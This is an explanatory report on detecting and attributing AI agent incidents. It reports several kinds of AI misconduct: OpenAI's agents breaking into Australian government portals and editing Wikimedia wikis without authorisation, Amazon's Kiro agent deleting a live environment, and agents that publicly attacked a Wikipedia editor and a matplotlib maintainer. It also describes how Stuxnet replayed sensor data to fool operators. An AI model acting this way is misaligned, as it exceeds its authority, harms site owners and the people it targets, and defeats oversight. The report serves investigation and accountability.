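| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | June | Configuration details, logs and website metadata | Confirmed by OpenAI |
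| Victorian health department | June | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics, using an exposed access key | Confirmed by OpenAI |

*Attempts and access at the six sites; the AIHW dates are for the attempts in Transluce's data*

OpenAI says its agents accessed no individual's records at any of the four Australian sites. Some press reports made the Medicare case sound worse. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information. Albanese said it held non-sensitive statistics on matters such as spending, so "non-public" is a safer description than "private" of what the agent reached.

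The agent's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a chronology based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried AIHW first, failed, and moved on to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June. That was still 18 June in the United States, so the date agrees with the one Albanese gave. The attempts on AIHW in Transluce's data came a day or two later, so they appear to be further attempts by the same agent or by others with similar questions.

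### Whether the Medicare access was a hack

Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to break in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent might have followed those directions. The files it wrote could also have come from normal use, because the portal seems to have generated an image file whenever a visitor requested a chart.

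OpenAI's statements fit a real intrusion better. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and had created and read back "a small test file", which would be an odd way to describe a chart. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published after Martin's article, the company admitted that its models had accessed government sites in ways "they were not authorised to", and it had little reason to exaggerate a break-in by its own models.

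The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but the later public account said that the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have learned more between the two, but outsiders couldn't check because neither the company nor the government had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote.

The dispute matters for detection as well as for blame. If the portal did offer the data to anyone who asked, the agent's first requests would have looked like any other visitor's. An alarm could have caught the agent only once it began running commands.

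### What the sites' staff noticed

Services Australia seems to have noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it, as Information Age's chronology shows no earlier alert. The email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September in an inbox where the public can report security problems, and staff opened it about 36 hours later during a daily check.

Agency staff treated OpenAI's email as a report of a software flaw. OpenAI had encouraged this by writing about a "security vulnerability", although the email also said that its model had used the flaw. After the weekend, the cybersecurity team set out to confirm the flaw, and the agency's security chief told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". The team confirmed it on 15 September, and the agency notified the national cybersecurity centre that day. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, though the original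 email had offered a briefing.

Checking the flaw first was sensible, since others could have been using it too. The flaw explained how the intruder got in, but the agency also needed to know what the intruder had done and whether it had visited other sites. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident.

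Even after OpenAI had identified its model, a journalist at Albanese's press conference raised a more familiar explanation, asking whether the AI had started this itself or a state actor was behind it. The question was fair, because almost all the evidence about the agent's instructions came from the company that ran it.

AIHW heard from OpenAI only on 24 September, a day after the Transluce study. OpenAI said the activity at AIHW had fallen below its threshold for disclosure because the access seemed consistent with public access. It did not say what the threshold was, and its explanation left out the failed attempts to get past AIHW's controls, which AIHW would have had good reason to want to know about. AIHW has not said publicly whether it saw those attempts in June, and neither the University of New Mexico nor Data USA appears to have commented on the attacks against them.

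*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes failed attempts by agents to hack a civil rights database at the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. Agents also probed many other American government sites with aggressive methods that fell short of hacking. The researchers found no case of agents accessing non-public information, and Bot Mutiny reports that officials in both countries saw no sign of a compromise. The officials may well have been right, but a check for successful break-ins could find none without revealing that an agent had tried.

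### The 84 days before Australia was told

Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government and then wrote to a public mailbox. The delay lasted 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, which press accounts usually round to three months.

For the first 55 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know either. Its security team found the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and had documented it by 12 August. The company then waited another 29 days because, it said, it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

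Albanese's complaint is strongest for those 29 days. The 55 days before them are more worrying for anyone who hopes developer logs will settle such cases, because OpenAI had a record of its agent's actions from the first morning but nobody had looked at it. According to Information Age, the review that found the record covered billions of runs. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes, in a list of related reports, that by early October OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day and had notified a sixth Australian government site.

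A victim could narrow that search by supplying a date and a web address, but only if it had noticed the intrusion and suspected an AI.

### Wikimedia's overloaded query service

In May, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, noticed a partial outage of its Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and programmers use to search Wikidata, a free database of facts. During the outage, half of the queries from outside timed out and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

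On 5 October, the foundation said in a statement that agents it believed were operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its public interfaces, crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service. It said this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage.

That claim is cautious, and the totals alone can't support a stronger one. For example, 300,000 queries would average about seven a minute over a month, which a large public service should be able to handle, but 83 a second if they all came within an hour. Some database queries also take far more work than others. To decide whether the agents caused the outage, the foundation would have to match the timing and workload of their queries to the failure, and compare them with everyone else's.

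The statement also described behaviour that looks less like ordinary crawling. Agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis, almost always on practice pages that general readers don't see. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that agents could use it to fetch data from elsewhere. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had not followed Wikipedia's rules for bot editing, which require disclosure and community approval. Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a note-taking tool the foundation hosts for the public. Others used Etherpad to keep notes on their tasks, but the foundation found no sign that they had coordinated there. It also found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

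The statement doesn't say what staff thought was causing the load in May. Crawlers run by people would have been the obvious explanation. The Wikimedia Foundation had reported, in slides for a meeting of internet engineers, that its bandwidth use had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of bots. It added that crawlers targeted any address in its infrastructure, including its bug tracker and code review site. Heavy traffic to Wikidata would therefore have looked like more crawling, and a few strange requests to a note-taking tool might have too.

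After other organisations had found OpenAI's agents on their sites, the foundation investigated whether its own sites had been "similarly affected", focusing on that company. Staff could have examined the records at any time since the spring, but now they had a specific hypothesis to check them against, much as the researchers who found DseWiki did when they examined old wiki pages.

Staff looking for OpenAI's agents are also more likely to attribute doubtful traffic to OpenAI than to another firm's crawler. The foundation seems aware of this, since it writes that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents and stresses how hard the attribution was. It has published a list of the edits so that others can check them. The millions of requests are harder to check because the evidence is mostly in the foundation's own logs. OpenAI did not respond to The Record's request for comment.

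### Why a few hostile requests attract no attention

The security company Imperva estimated that automated programs generated 51 percent of web traffic in 2024. Much of this traffic is useful, such as requests from the crawlers that index pages for search engines, and much of the rest is a nuisance.

Attacks are routine too. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up a decoy server to attract hackers and recorded 8,130,731 attempts in about three months, roughly one a second. They identified eight potential AI agents by using hidden instructions that a language model might obey and by measuring how fast the attackers responded. Their decoy offered a remote login, so a statistics website would see a different mix. The agent count also predates the 2026 surge, so the millions of ordinary attempts are the more lasting finding.

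No one can investigate each attack at that rate. A typical defence compares each request with the patterns of known attacks, refuses any that match and logs them. Say a university library gets 10,000 such requests a day and an agent adds another 12. Checking each one for a minute would take about 167 hours a day. The staff will look into a request that got through or a sudden jump in the total, so they won't look into the agent's 12 failed requests.

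"Just another bot" is therefore a good default explanation for a blocked request. It is nearly always right, and the library loses almost nothing when it's wrong, because the request failed whoever sent it. But the mistake may harm somebody else, because an agent that fails at one site can try the next, as OpenAI's agent did when it moved from AIHW to the Medicare portal. That switch probably happened too fast for any warning to help. However, the attack on Data USA, which Cable and colleagues link to the same company's agents, came three weeks before the Medicare intrusion, which left time for a warning.

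Data USA would have had trouble tracing the request. Because urlquery.net opens pages on its users' behalf, a site would normally have seen the service's address, not OpenAI's. An analyst who looked up the address would have found a legitimate security company and might reasonably have concluded that somebody was checking a link. The service could have seen the pattern much more easily, because thousands of similar requests for different sites passed through it from mid-April. It is not publicly known whether its staff noticed them.

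The sequence of requests could have revealed the agents. A program that scans the whole web for weak sites tries the same attacks on every site, whatever the site publishes. These agents requested a particular statistic, were refused, and then attacked the system that held it. Few criminals would attack a system for aggregate figures on skin medicines. But an analyst can see this pattern only by reading the harmless and hostile requests together, and a filter that picks out hostile requests separates them.

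As at Hugging Face, recognising an AI would not show whether anyone had ordered the attack. Many people now ask AI assistants to look up statistics, so an AI's requests for them may be ordinary use.

The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to make their systems easy for nonprofit site owners to identify. When an agent connects to a site directly, the administrator would then know which company to contact. This would help less with requests that arrive through a third party such as urlquery.net, unless that service also passed on the agent's identity.

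## Natanz and Amazon: failures explained as faults and user error

Staff can't safely ignore broken machinery or a stopped service as they can a blocked request, but they still look first to the causes they know. At Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, experts spent months blaming broken equipment on poor workmanship while malware called Stuxnet was attacking the plant. Stuxnet contained no AI, and people had ordered its use, but it shows how long deliberate damage can be mistaken for ordinary faults. At Amazon, employees knew that an AI agent had played a part in an outage in December 2025, and the dispute was over whether to blame the agent or the person who ran it.

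### Broken centrifuges at Natanz

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Natanz used IR-1 centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical study of Stuxnet, describes the IR-1 as an obsolete European design that Iran never managed to run reliably. Iran compensated by using large numbers of centrifuges and a protection system that closed off a failing one so that its neighbours could keep running until staff replaced it. Control-room screens showed working centrifuges as green dots and closed-off ones as grey. An official photograph of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 shows two grey dots, so Iran evidently didn't find them embarrassing.

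*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites a normal centrifuge failure rate of up to 10 percent a year. The figure comes from officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges in November 2009, so about 435 breakages in six months would have been unremarkable.

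The number that left the plant that winter was at least twice as high. In *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* (Washington Post, February 2011), Warrick reports that IAEA cameras at the plant's doors recorded workers hauling out many crates of broken equipment over about six months from late 2009. Two European diplomats with access to the agency's files put the total at 900 to 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues also estimate about 1,000, while Zetter (2011), in Wired, gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000.

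These counts may overstate the damage. In *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, Sanger (2012) reports that Iranian staff also removed centrifuges that seemed to be working. Sanger's sources date a loss of just under 1,000 centrifuges to the summer of 2010, but the inspection data support the earlier date. By 31 January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant.

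If centrifuges broke independently at the normal rate, 900 failures in six months would be almost impossible, so chance is a poor explanation. A bad batch of parts is a better one, because it would make many machines fail together. Albright and colleagues found this possible but awkward, because the affected section was the second that Iran had built, and they thought it unusual for the second set of machines to be worse than the first. Bad parts also wouldn't explain why the machines had run for so long before failing.

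### The explanations offered at the time

In February 2010, four months before anyone outside identified Stuxnet, the crates were still leaving Natanz. Most outside experts blamed equipment failures, according to a Washington Post story that the Nevada Appeal carried that month. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists said that the Iranians were trying to copy old European technology and "doing a really bad job of it". Some officials suspected Iran of faking the poor results to hide its real capability. The story also cited a draft study by David Albright, which said the plant had performed so badly that sabotage could not be ruled out.

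The inspectors who examined the removed machines could not work out why they had failed either, Warrick reports. Iranian officials told them that the machines had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing. Albright and Walrond (2010) point out in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* that Iran had no duty to explain more than that. They thought Iran might simply be moving some centrifuges to another site.

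Sabotage was on the list of possible causes partly because it had happened before. In 2006, power supplies for Iran's centrifuges blew up after the United States tampered with them, according to the Belfer Center. That history would have encouraged investigators to look for more tampered parts, but it gave them much less reason to suspect the programs that ran the motors and valves. An investigator could therefore have ruled out sabotage after testing only for the kind they knew.

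### What the control room could see

Langner found two attacks in the code. The earlier one closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and strained their rotors, the spinning tubes at their centre. Before closing the valves, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop to the operators' screens and any automatic alarms. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this version attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a section, which could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

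The later attack, from 2009, raised the rotors' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it sent commands to slow them to 120 and bring them back up over 50 minutes. Either change could crack a rotor, though not necessarily at once.

Langner says this second attack simply suspended the normal control program, rather than replaying the 21-second recording that many accounts attribute to it too. Suspending the program also stopped it from updating the speeds in the controller's memory. Any screen that took its figures from there would have gone on showing the last normal speed, which would have looked right because the rotors normally run at a constant speed. Langner isn't sure that anyone at Natanz had such a screen. Staff might also have heard 164 motors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

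The speed attack did not hide the broken centrifuges. The protection system kept closing them off, and they presumably appeared as grey dots, as broken centrifuges had for years. Langner thinks the attackers avoided wrecking hundreds of machines at once because engineers examining that much wreckage would have found the cause fairly easily.

### How outsiders found the malware

In July 2009, an engineer at Neda, an Iranian control-systems company, came close to discovering Stuxnet. The attackers had infected Neda, probably as a route into the Natanz plant. Zetter recounts in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World’s First Digital Weapon* that the engineer wrote on a Siemens user forum about an error that had appeared on all his company's computers. He suspected, correctly, that a virus was spreading on flash drives, because files copied by disc caused no trouble. But he and his colleagues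 scanned their machines and found nothing. Antivirus programs mostly look for malware that somebody has already identified, so the clean scan was weak evidence against a new virus.

In June 2010, Sergey Ulasen of VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, was investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting when he found malicious files on one of them, though nobody had asked him about centrifuges. After his company alerted the industry, the security firm Symantec and Langner's team analyzed the code and worked out what kind of equipment it was meant to damage. Their work also explained an early version of Stuxnet that somebody had submitted in 2007 to VirusTotal, a shared malware-checking service, and that no antivirus company had understood.

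The best clue to the target was the frequency to which the code returned motors, 1,064 hertz. A government official had told Albright's institute in 2008 that this was the IR-1's nominal frequency. The code's highest frequency, 1,410 hertz, was close to the point at which an IR-1 rotor flies apart. Code written for another factory would be very unlikely to match the IR-1 on both frequencies.

That is strong evidence of what Stuxnet was designed to attack, but weaker evidence that it broke the thousand machines. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the two brands of motor controller that the code looked for. Langner accepts that the 2009 problems could in theory have had a completely different cause. But Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had created problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", though the head of Iran's atomic agency had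 said days earlier that staff had stopped the virus before it did harm. The attack on Natanz is therefore well established, but the number of centrifuges it destroyed is an estimate.

In December 2010, after Stuxnet had become famous, the Christian Science Monitor's *Chief obstacle to Iran's nuclear effort* still named bad technology as the main problem. This was partly right, because the IR-1 centrifuge often broke without sabotage. That also made a few hundred extra failures easy to explain as ordinary faults.

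### What Iran's engineers believed

Popular versions of the story have the engineers at Natanz blaming their own parts and their own incompetence. The evidence for this is thin.

| Claim about the Iranians | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| They were replacing idle machines that needed refurbishing | Iranian officials' statement to inspectors |
| They could not explain the failures | Intercepted messages, as anonymous officials described them to Sanger |
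| They distrusted their instruments and posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw | Talk within the IAEA, reported by Sanger |
| They shut down whole groups of 164 machines to look for sabotage, and fired people | Anonymous officials and participants in the attack |
| They blamed bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence | What one of the attack's designers said the attackers had expected |

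*Evidence about beliefs inside the plant before Stuxnet became public*

None of these accounts quotes an engineer from the plant. The statement to inspectors is the best documented, but it reflects what Iran wanted the IAEA to hear, and the engineers may have believed something else. The claim about bad parts describes what the attackers planned, which can easily be retold as what happened. The participants also had a reason to make the Iranians look foolish. Langner remarks that officials seemed eager to take credit for the operation.

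If the search for sabotage did take place, someone at Natanz was right to suspect sabotage but looked in the wrong place. The radioing from the plant floor suggests the same suspicion, because it makes sense only if someone had begun to doubt the screens, although faulty sensors would be enough to explain that doubt.

### Amazon's thirteen-hour interruption

Nobody at Amazon had tried to hide anything. In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, stopped working for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, change it. This account comes from four people who spoke to the Financial Times for *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026. They said Kiro decided that the best way forward was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran.

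The system was Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. The Decoder reports that the interruption affected one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China, out of 39 regions worldwide. Amazon replied publicly that its other services, including storage and computing, kept running and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The interruption was much smaller than the 15-hour AWS failure of October 2025, which took ChatGPT and many other services offline.

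Amazon blamed the incident on "user error, not AI error". It said that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" because of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an account can take on). The company called AI's involvement a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands.

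Employees told the Financial Times that an earlier disruption had involved another of Amazon's AI tools, Q Developer. Before the article was published, Amazon said that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the earlier disruption had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Afterwards, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements could both be true if the earlier disruption affected only an internal system, but then the denial would not rule out that the disruption happened.

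### User error and AI error

An independent speed gauge could have exposed the attack at Natanz. More evidence would do less to settle the argument at Amazon, because Amazon doesn't dispute in its reply that Kiro was involved or that it deleted the environment.

Amazon's description explains why the deletion was possible, and the employees' explains why it happened. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the permissions it had would have done no harm that day if it had chosen a less destructive repair. An investigator could reasonably list both causes. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which addresses both causes because it would catch a careless engineer or a careless agent.

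Amazon's claim of "coincidence" is harder to defend. Gizmodo wrote that a person could have made the same error, but an agent made this one. Amazon would have a good argument if engineers with the same permissions, fixing the same fault, chose deletion about as often as Kiro does. The company told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the article gives no figures.

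"User error" is also vague about which user, since the engineer who ran Kiro may not be the person who misconfigured the role. Employees said that engineers normally need a second person's approval for such changes but that these engineers had not needed it, which seems more like a gap in the company's rules than one person's mistake.

Both sides had reasons to prefer their own wording. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells agents to its cloud customers, so a story about an agent breaking the cloud is especially unwelcome. The employees were anonymous, and some of those who spoke to the Financial Times doubted that AI tools were much use for most of their work. At the time, Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use the tools every week.

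Whether this was rogue AI activity depends on what the engineer asked Kiro to do, and neither side has published the instruction. If the task was to fix a fault and Kiro chose by itself to delete a live system, it overstepped the task, however broad its permissions were. If the engineer had approved a plan that included the deletion, Kiro did what it was told. One senior employee said that the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which supports the first reading. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", but this is an AI-generated summary, and the Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed the changes.

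### The outages of March 2026

The same argument came up a few weeks later over a run of outages at Amazon's online shop. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a briefing note for a meeting about them. The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and new uses of AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards.

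Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the reference to AI was removed from the document before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that even in that case an engineering team's error was the cause, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too widely.

These outages are weaker evidence about agents than the one in December, because an "AI-assisted change" could be code that an agent wrote and installed by itself, or a few lines that an engineer accepted from an assistant and then checked. An editor may have deleted the reference to AI to correct an error in the first draft, or to avoid a bad headline. Either way, anyone who later read only the final document would find no mention of AI.

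### An agent with an employee's permissions

Amazon's staff knew Kiro was involved because an engineer had chosen to use it. Someone with only the system's records might not have found that out. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them the same permissions.

A computer system generally decides whether to carry out a command by checking which account or role sent it, and it records that account or role in its log. If an agent works through an employee's account, the log will show the employee. The agent may add its own label or keep a separate history, but an investigator has to know an agent was involved before looking for either.

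Suppose an engineer at an insurance company asks an AI agent to free some disk space and goes to lunch. The agent deletes the archive of old claims. The log shows that the deletion came from the engineer's account and laptop during working hours. With no unfamiliar address or sign of a stolen password, the investigator has little reason to look outside the company and is left to suspect that the engineer was careless or had a grudge. Under the usual incident categories, the actor would be an internal software developer, and the action would be either a mistake or misuse of access.

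Error and sabotage are both sensible default explanations, because employees do delete the wrong things and a few do it on purpose. The engineer's denial would hardly change the odds, since a guilty person would deny it too, and "the agent did it" is a convenient excuse. A door record that places the engineer in the canteen at the time is better evidence, but the engineer could have set a script to run at noon, or a colleague could have used an unlocked laptop.

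The agent's history, if the laptop kept one, could show which commands came from the agent. It would clear the engineer only if it also included what the engineer had told the agent to do. A resentful employee could tell an agent to delete the archive and then blame the agent, and the access log would look the same as if the agent had acted on its own.

Wrongly attributing a failure to user error means blaming a particular person for it. Sanger's sources said the Iranians fired people during the failures at Natanz, but didn't say why. Stuxnet probably got into the plant on the laptops and memory sticks of contractors who didn't know they were carrying it. Langner writes that industrial security specialists had discussed the insider threat for years but had completely overlooked insiders who help an attacker unwittingly.

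The insurance company's engineer is less innocent than those contractors, having started the agent and left it alone, and might fairly be called careless. Calling the engineer a saboteur would be unfair and would lead to the wrong remedy, because the company could dismiss the engineer and then give a replacement the same agent with the same permissions.

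## TomWikiAssist and other agents that turned out to have an operator

The insurance company blamed an engineer for something an agent did. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of believing that an AI acted on its own when a person was directing it. In early 2026, two agents became briefly famous for turning on people who had rejected their work. Both agents had operators, who later described their instructions to them.

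### An agent on Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model run continuously and use online accounts. An editor blocked the account for running a bot without approval.

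The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. One editor posted a string of text that can make Claude-based systems stop responding, and the agent stopped replying. Some days later, the editor who had blocked it asked what it was for. It answered at length on its talk page, a discussion page that blocked users can normally still edit, and volunteered its operator's full name. Someone posted the string again, this time without effect. The agent accused that editor of harassment and asked others to file a complaint for it, and an administrator then locked it out of the talk page too. It later wrote about the episode on its own blog and on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

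An editor had asked the agent whether its operator told it to edit Wikipedia or whether it decided to itself. TomWikiAssist (2026) answered in *The Interrogation* that the operator set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and the operator did not review the edits before they appeared. Anyone who read only this blog post would have thought the agent was largely independent and had a grievance.

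The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent. He told the news site 404 Media that he had set the agent to work because Wikipedia lacked important material, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). He also said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. Jacobs may therefore have prompted the post that plays down his role, so the post is poor evidence that the agent acted independently. Its account of the editing could still be accurate. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that Jacobs told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, which is consistent with that account.

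Gizmodo concluded that the agent was acting like a person on its owner's instructions. That is a stronger claim than "might have suggested", which could mean that Jacobs proposed a topic, dictated the complaints or did neither.

The other evidence of his involvement came from the editor the agent had accused. The editor searched the agent's code on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, and found signs that the operator had changed it between the two attempts to stop the agent. If so, he was maintaining the agent while Wikipedia was trying to shut it down, but that doesn't show that he told it to complain. The agent could also have made the change itself if it had access to his account, because GitHub records which account saved a change.

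The effect of the change is also uncertain. The Wikipedian writes that the string worked the first time, but Gizmodo writes that it failed, and the agent wrote in its post that such strings don't affect it. If the string never worked, the agent may have gone quiet because of the block, and the operator may have edited the code for an unrelated reason.

Jacobs had sent the agent to Wikipedia to make the edits, so they were not rogue AI activity, even though they broke the site's rules. The complaint against the editor is harder to classify because nobody has published the instructions the agent had at the time.

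### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

A month earlier, an agent called MJ Rathbun had proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long.

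At first nobody claimed the agent. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's series of blog posts, uses its public GitHub activity to reconstruct what it had been doing. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning, and the attack appeared 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. A person could not have kept that up by hand, so the activity is good evidence that software was running by itself. But as Shambaugh recognised, it can't show whether the operator ordered the attack. The operator could have done so in a single private message, which GitHub would not have recorded.

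The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. The operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own schedule and blog frequently about its work. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

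The operator also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session and can rewrite. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down, and to push back when necessary. The operator did not know when some of these lines had appeared, so the agent may have written those lines itself.

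| Agent | Conduct | What the operator is known to have said |
|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist | Editing Wikipedia | Told it to |
| TomWikiAssist | Choosing the articles | Left it to the agent |
| TomWikiAssist | Complaining about an editor on its talk page | Nothing public |
| TomWikiAssist | Writing about the block elsewhere | "Might have suggested" it |
| MJ Rathbun | Proposing code changes and blogging | Told it to |
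| MJ Rathbun | Answering maintainers | Left it to the agent |
| MJ Rathbun | Attacking Shambaugh | Denies ordering or reading it |

*How much of each agent's conduct was instructed, mostly on the operators' own word*

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human either wrote it while posing as an AI or had a chatbot write it in an ordinary chat. He favours the first explanation partly because the agent researched quickly, made factual errors and wrote in a typical AI style, unlike the operator's misspelt prose.

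Those clues make it unlikely that a human wrote the post, but they would all be the same if the operator had typed "write something nasty about him". Only a few items on Shambaugh's list help distinguish an agent that was told to attack from one that wasn't. The agent later posted an apology and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling. The personality file provides something like a motive, though the operator could have invented it. The operator's denial is no stronger evidence than the insurance engineer's. The agent also kept running for six days after the attack, which counts somewhat against the operator. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports an apology to Shambaugh but no explanation for those six days.

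The full messages between the operator and the agent could settle the question, but nobody else has seen them. The developers' logs would help less than usual, because the operator rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

If the operator is telling the truth, the attack was a mild case of rogue AI activity, because the operator told the agent to answer as it liked but didn't tell it to denounce a named person. The operator also gave the agent a file about never backing down, however, and so can't be very surprised by the result.

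### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion site for agents only. Within days, agents there appeared to have founded a religion, claimed consciousness and written manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites two findings that undermined this impression. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent.

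Neither finding shows who was behind a particular post, so Li examined the timing. OpenClaw agents on Moltbook wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, look at the site and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post immediately breaks this rhythm. Li measured how irregularly an account posted with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give a coefficient of about 1.4.

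Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this test, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and 29.9 percent were unclear.

Shambaugh cites this study as estimating that 54 percent of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots, though he says he isn't sure what the figure reflects. The figure is a share of accounts, not posts, and it excludes more than 80 percent of the 55,932 agents in the data because they posted too little. It also includes agents whose owners prompted them only occasionally. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of posts that people directed.

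The timing test can also be wrong in both directions. An owner can schedule promotional posts at regular intervals, and an unreliable server can make an undirected agent post at irregular ones. The test might well have classified OpenAI's agents on DseWiki as human-influenced because they posted in surges.

Li looked for other signs of human influence in what the accounts posted and who owned them, but neither was clearly related to timing. The main check was therefore a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which agents needed new login credentials. Li reports that 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterward had irregular timing, and concludes that human-run agents came back first because their owners were there to log them in. But Li also writes that scheduled agents came back before human operators because they needed no manual reconfiguration. These explanations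 contradict each other, so the shutdown gives the timing test little support.

Li traced six of the site's viral themes to their first appearance. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and three began with an irregular one. Li attributes a fourth theme, manifestos against humanity, to people mainly because such posts became a seventh as common after the shutdown, although the timing of the first account to post one was ambiguous.

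Four accounts also posted about 131,000 comments, nearly a third of those in Li's initial data, almost all on 5 February. When several of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person probably ran all four with a script, though the comments were more varied than one would expect from a single operator.

A high volume of posts shows only that software did the posting. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community (2026)* found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three or four minutes, but did not check whether every account on the site was non-human.

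### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can take these cases as a reason to look for the person behind any AI reported to have acted on its own.

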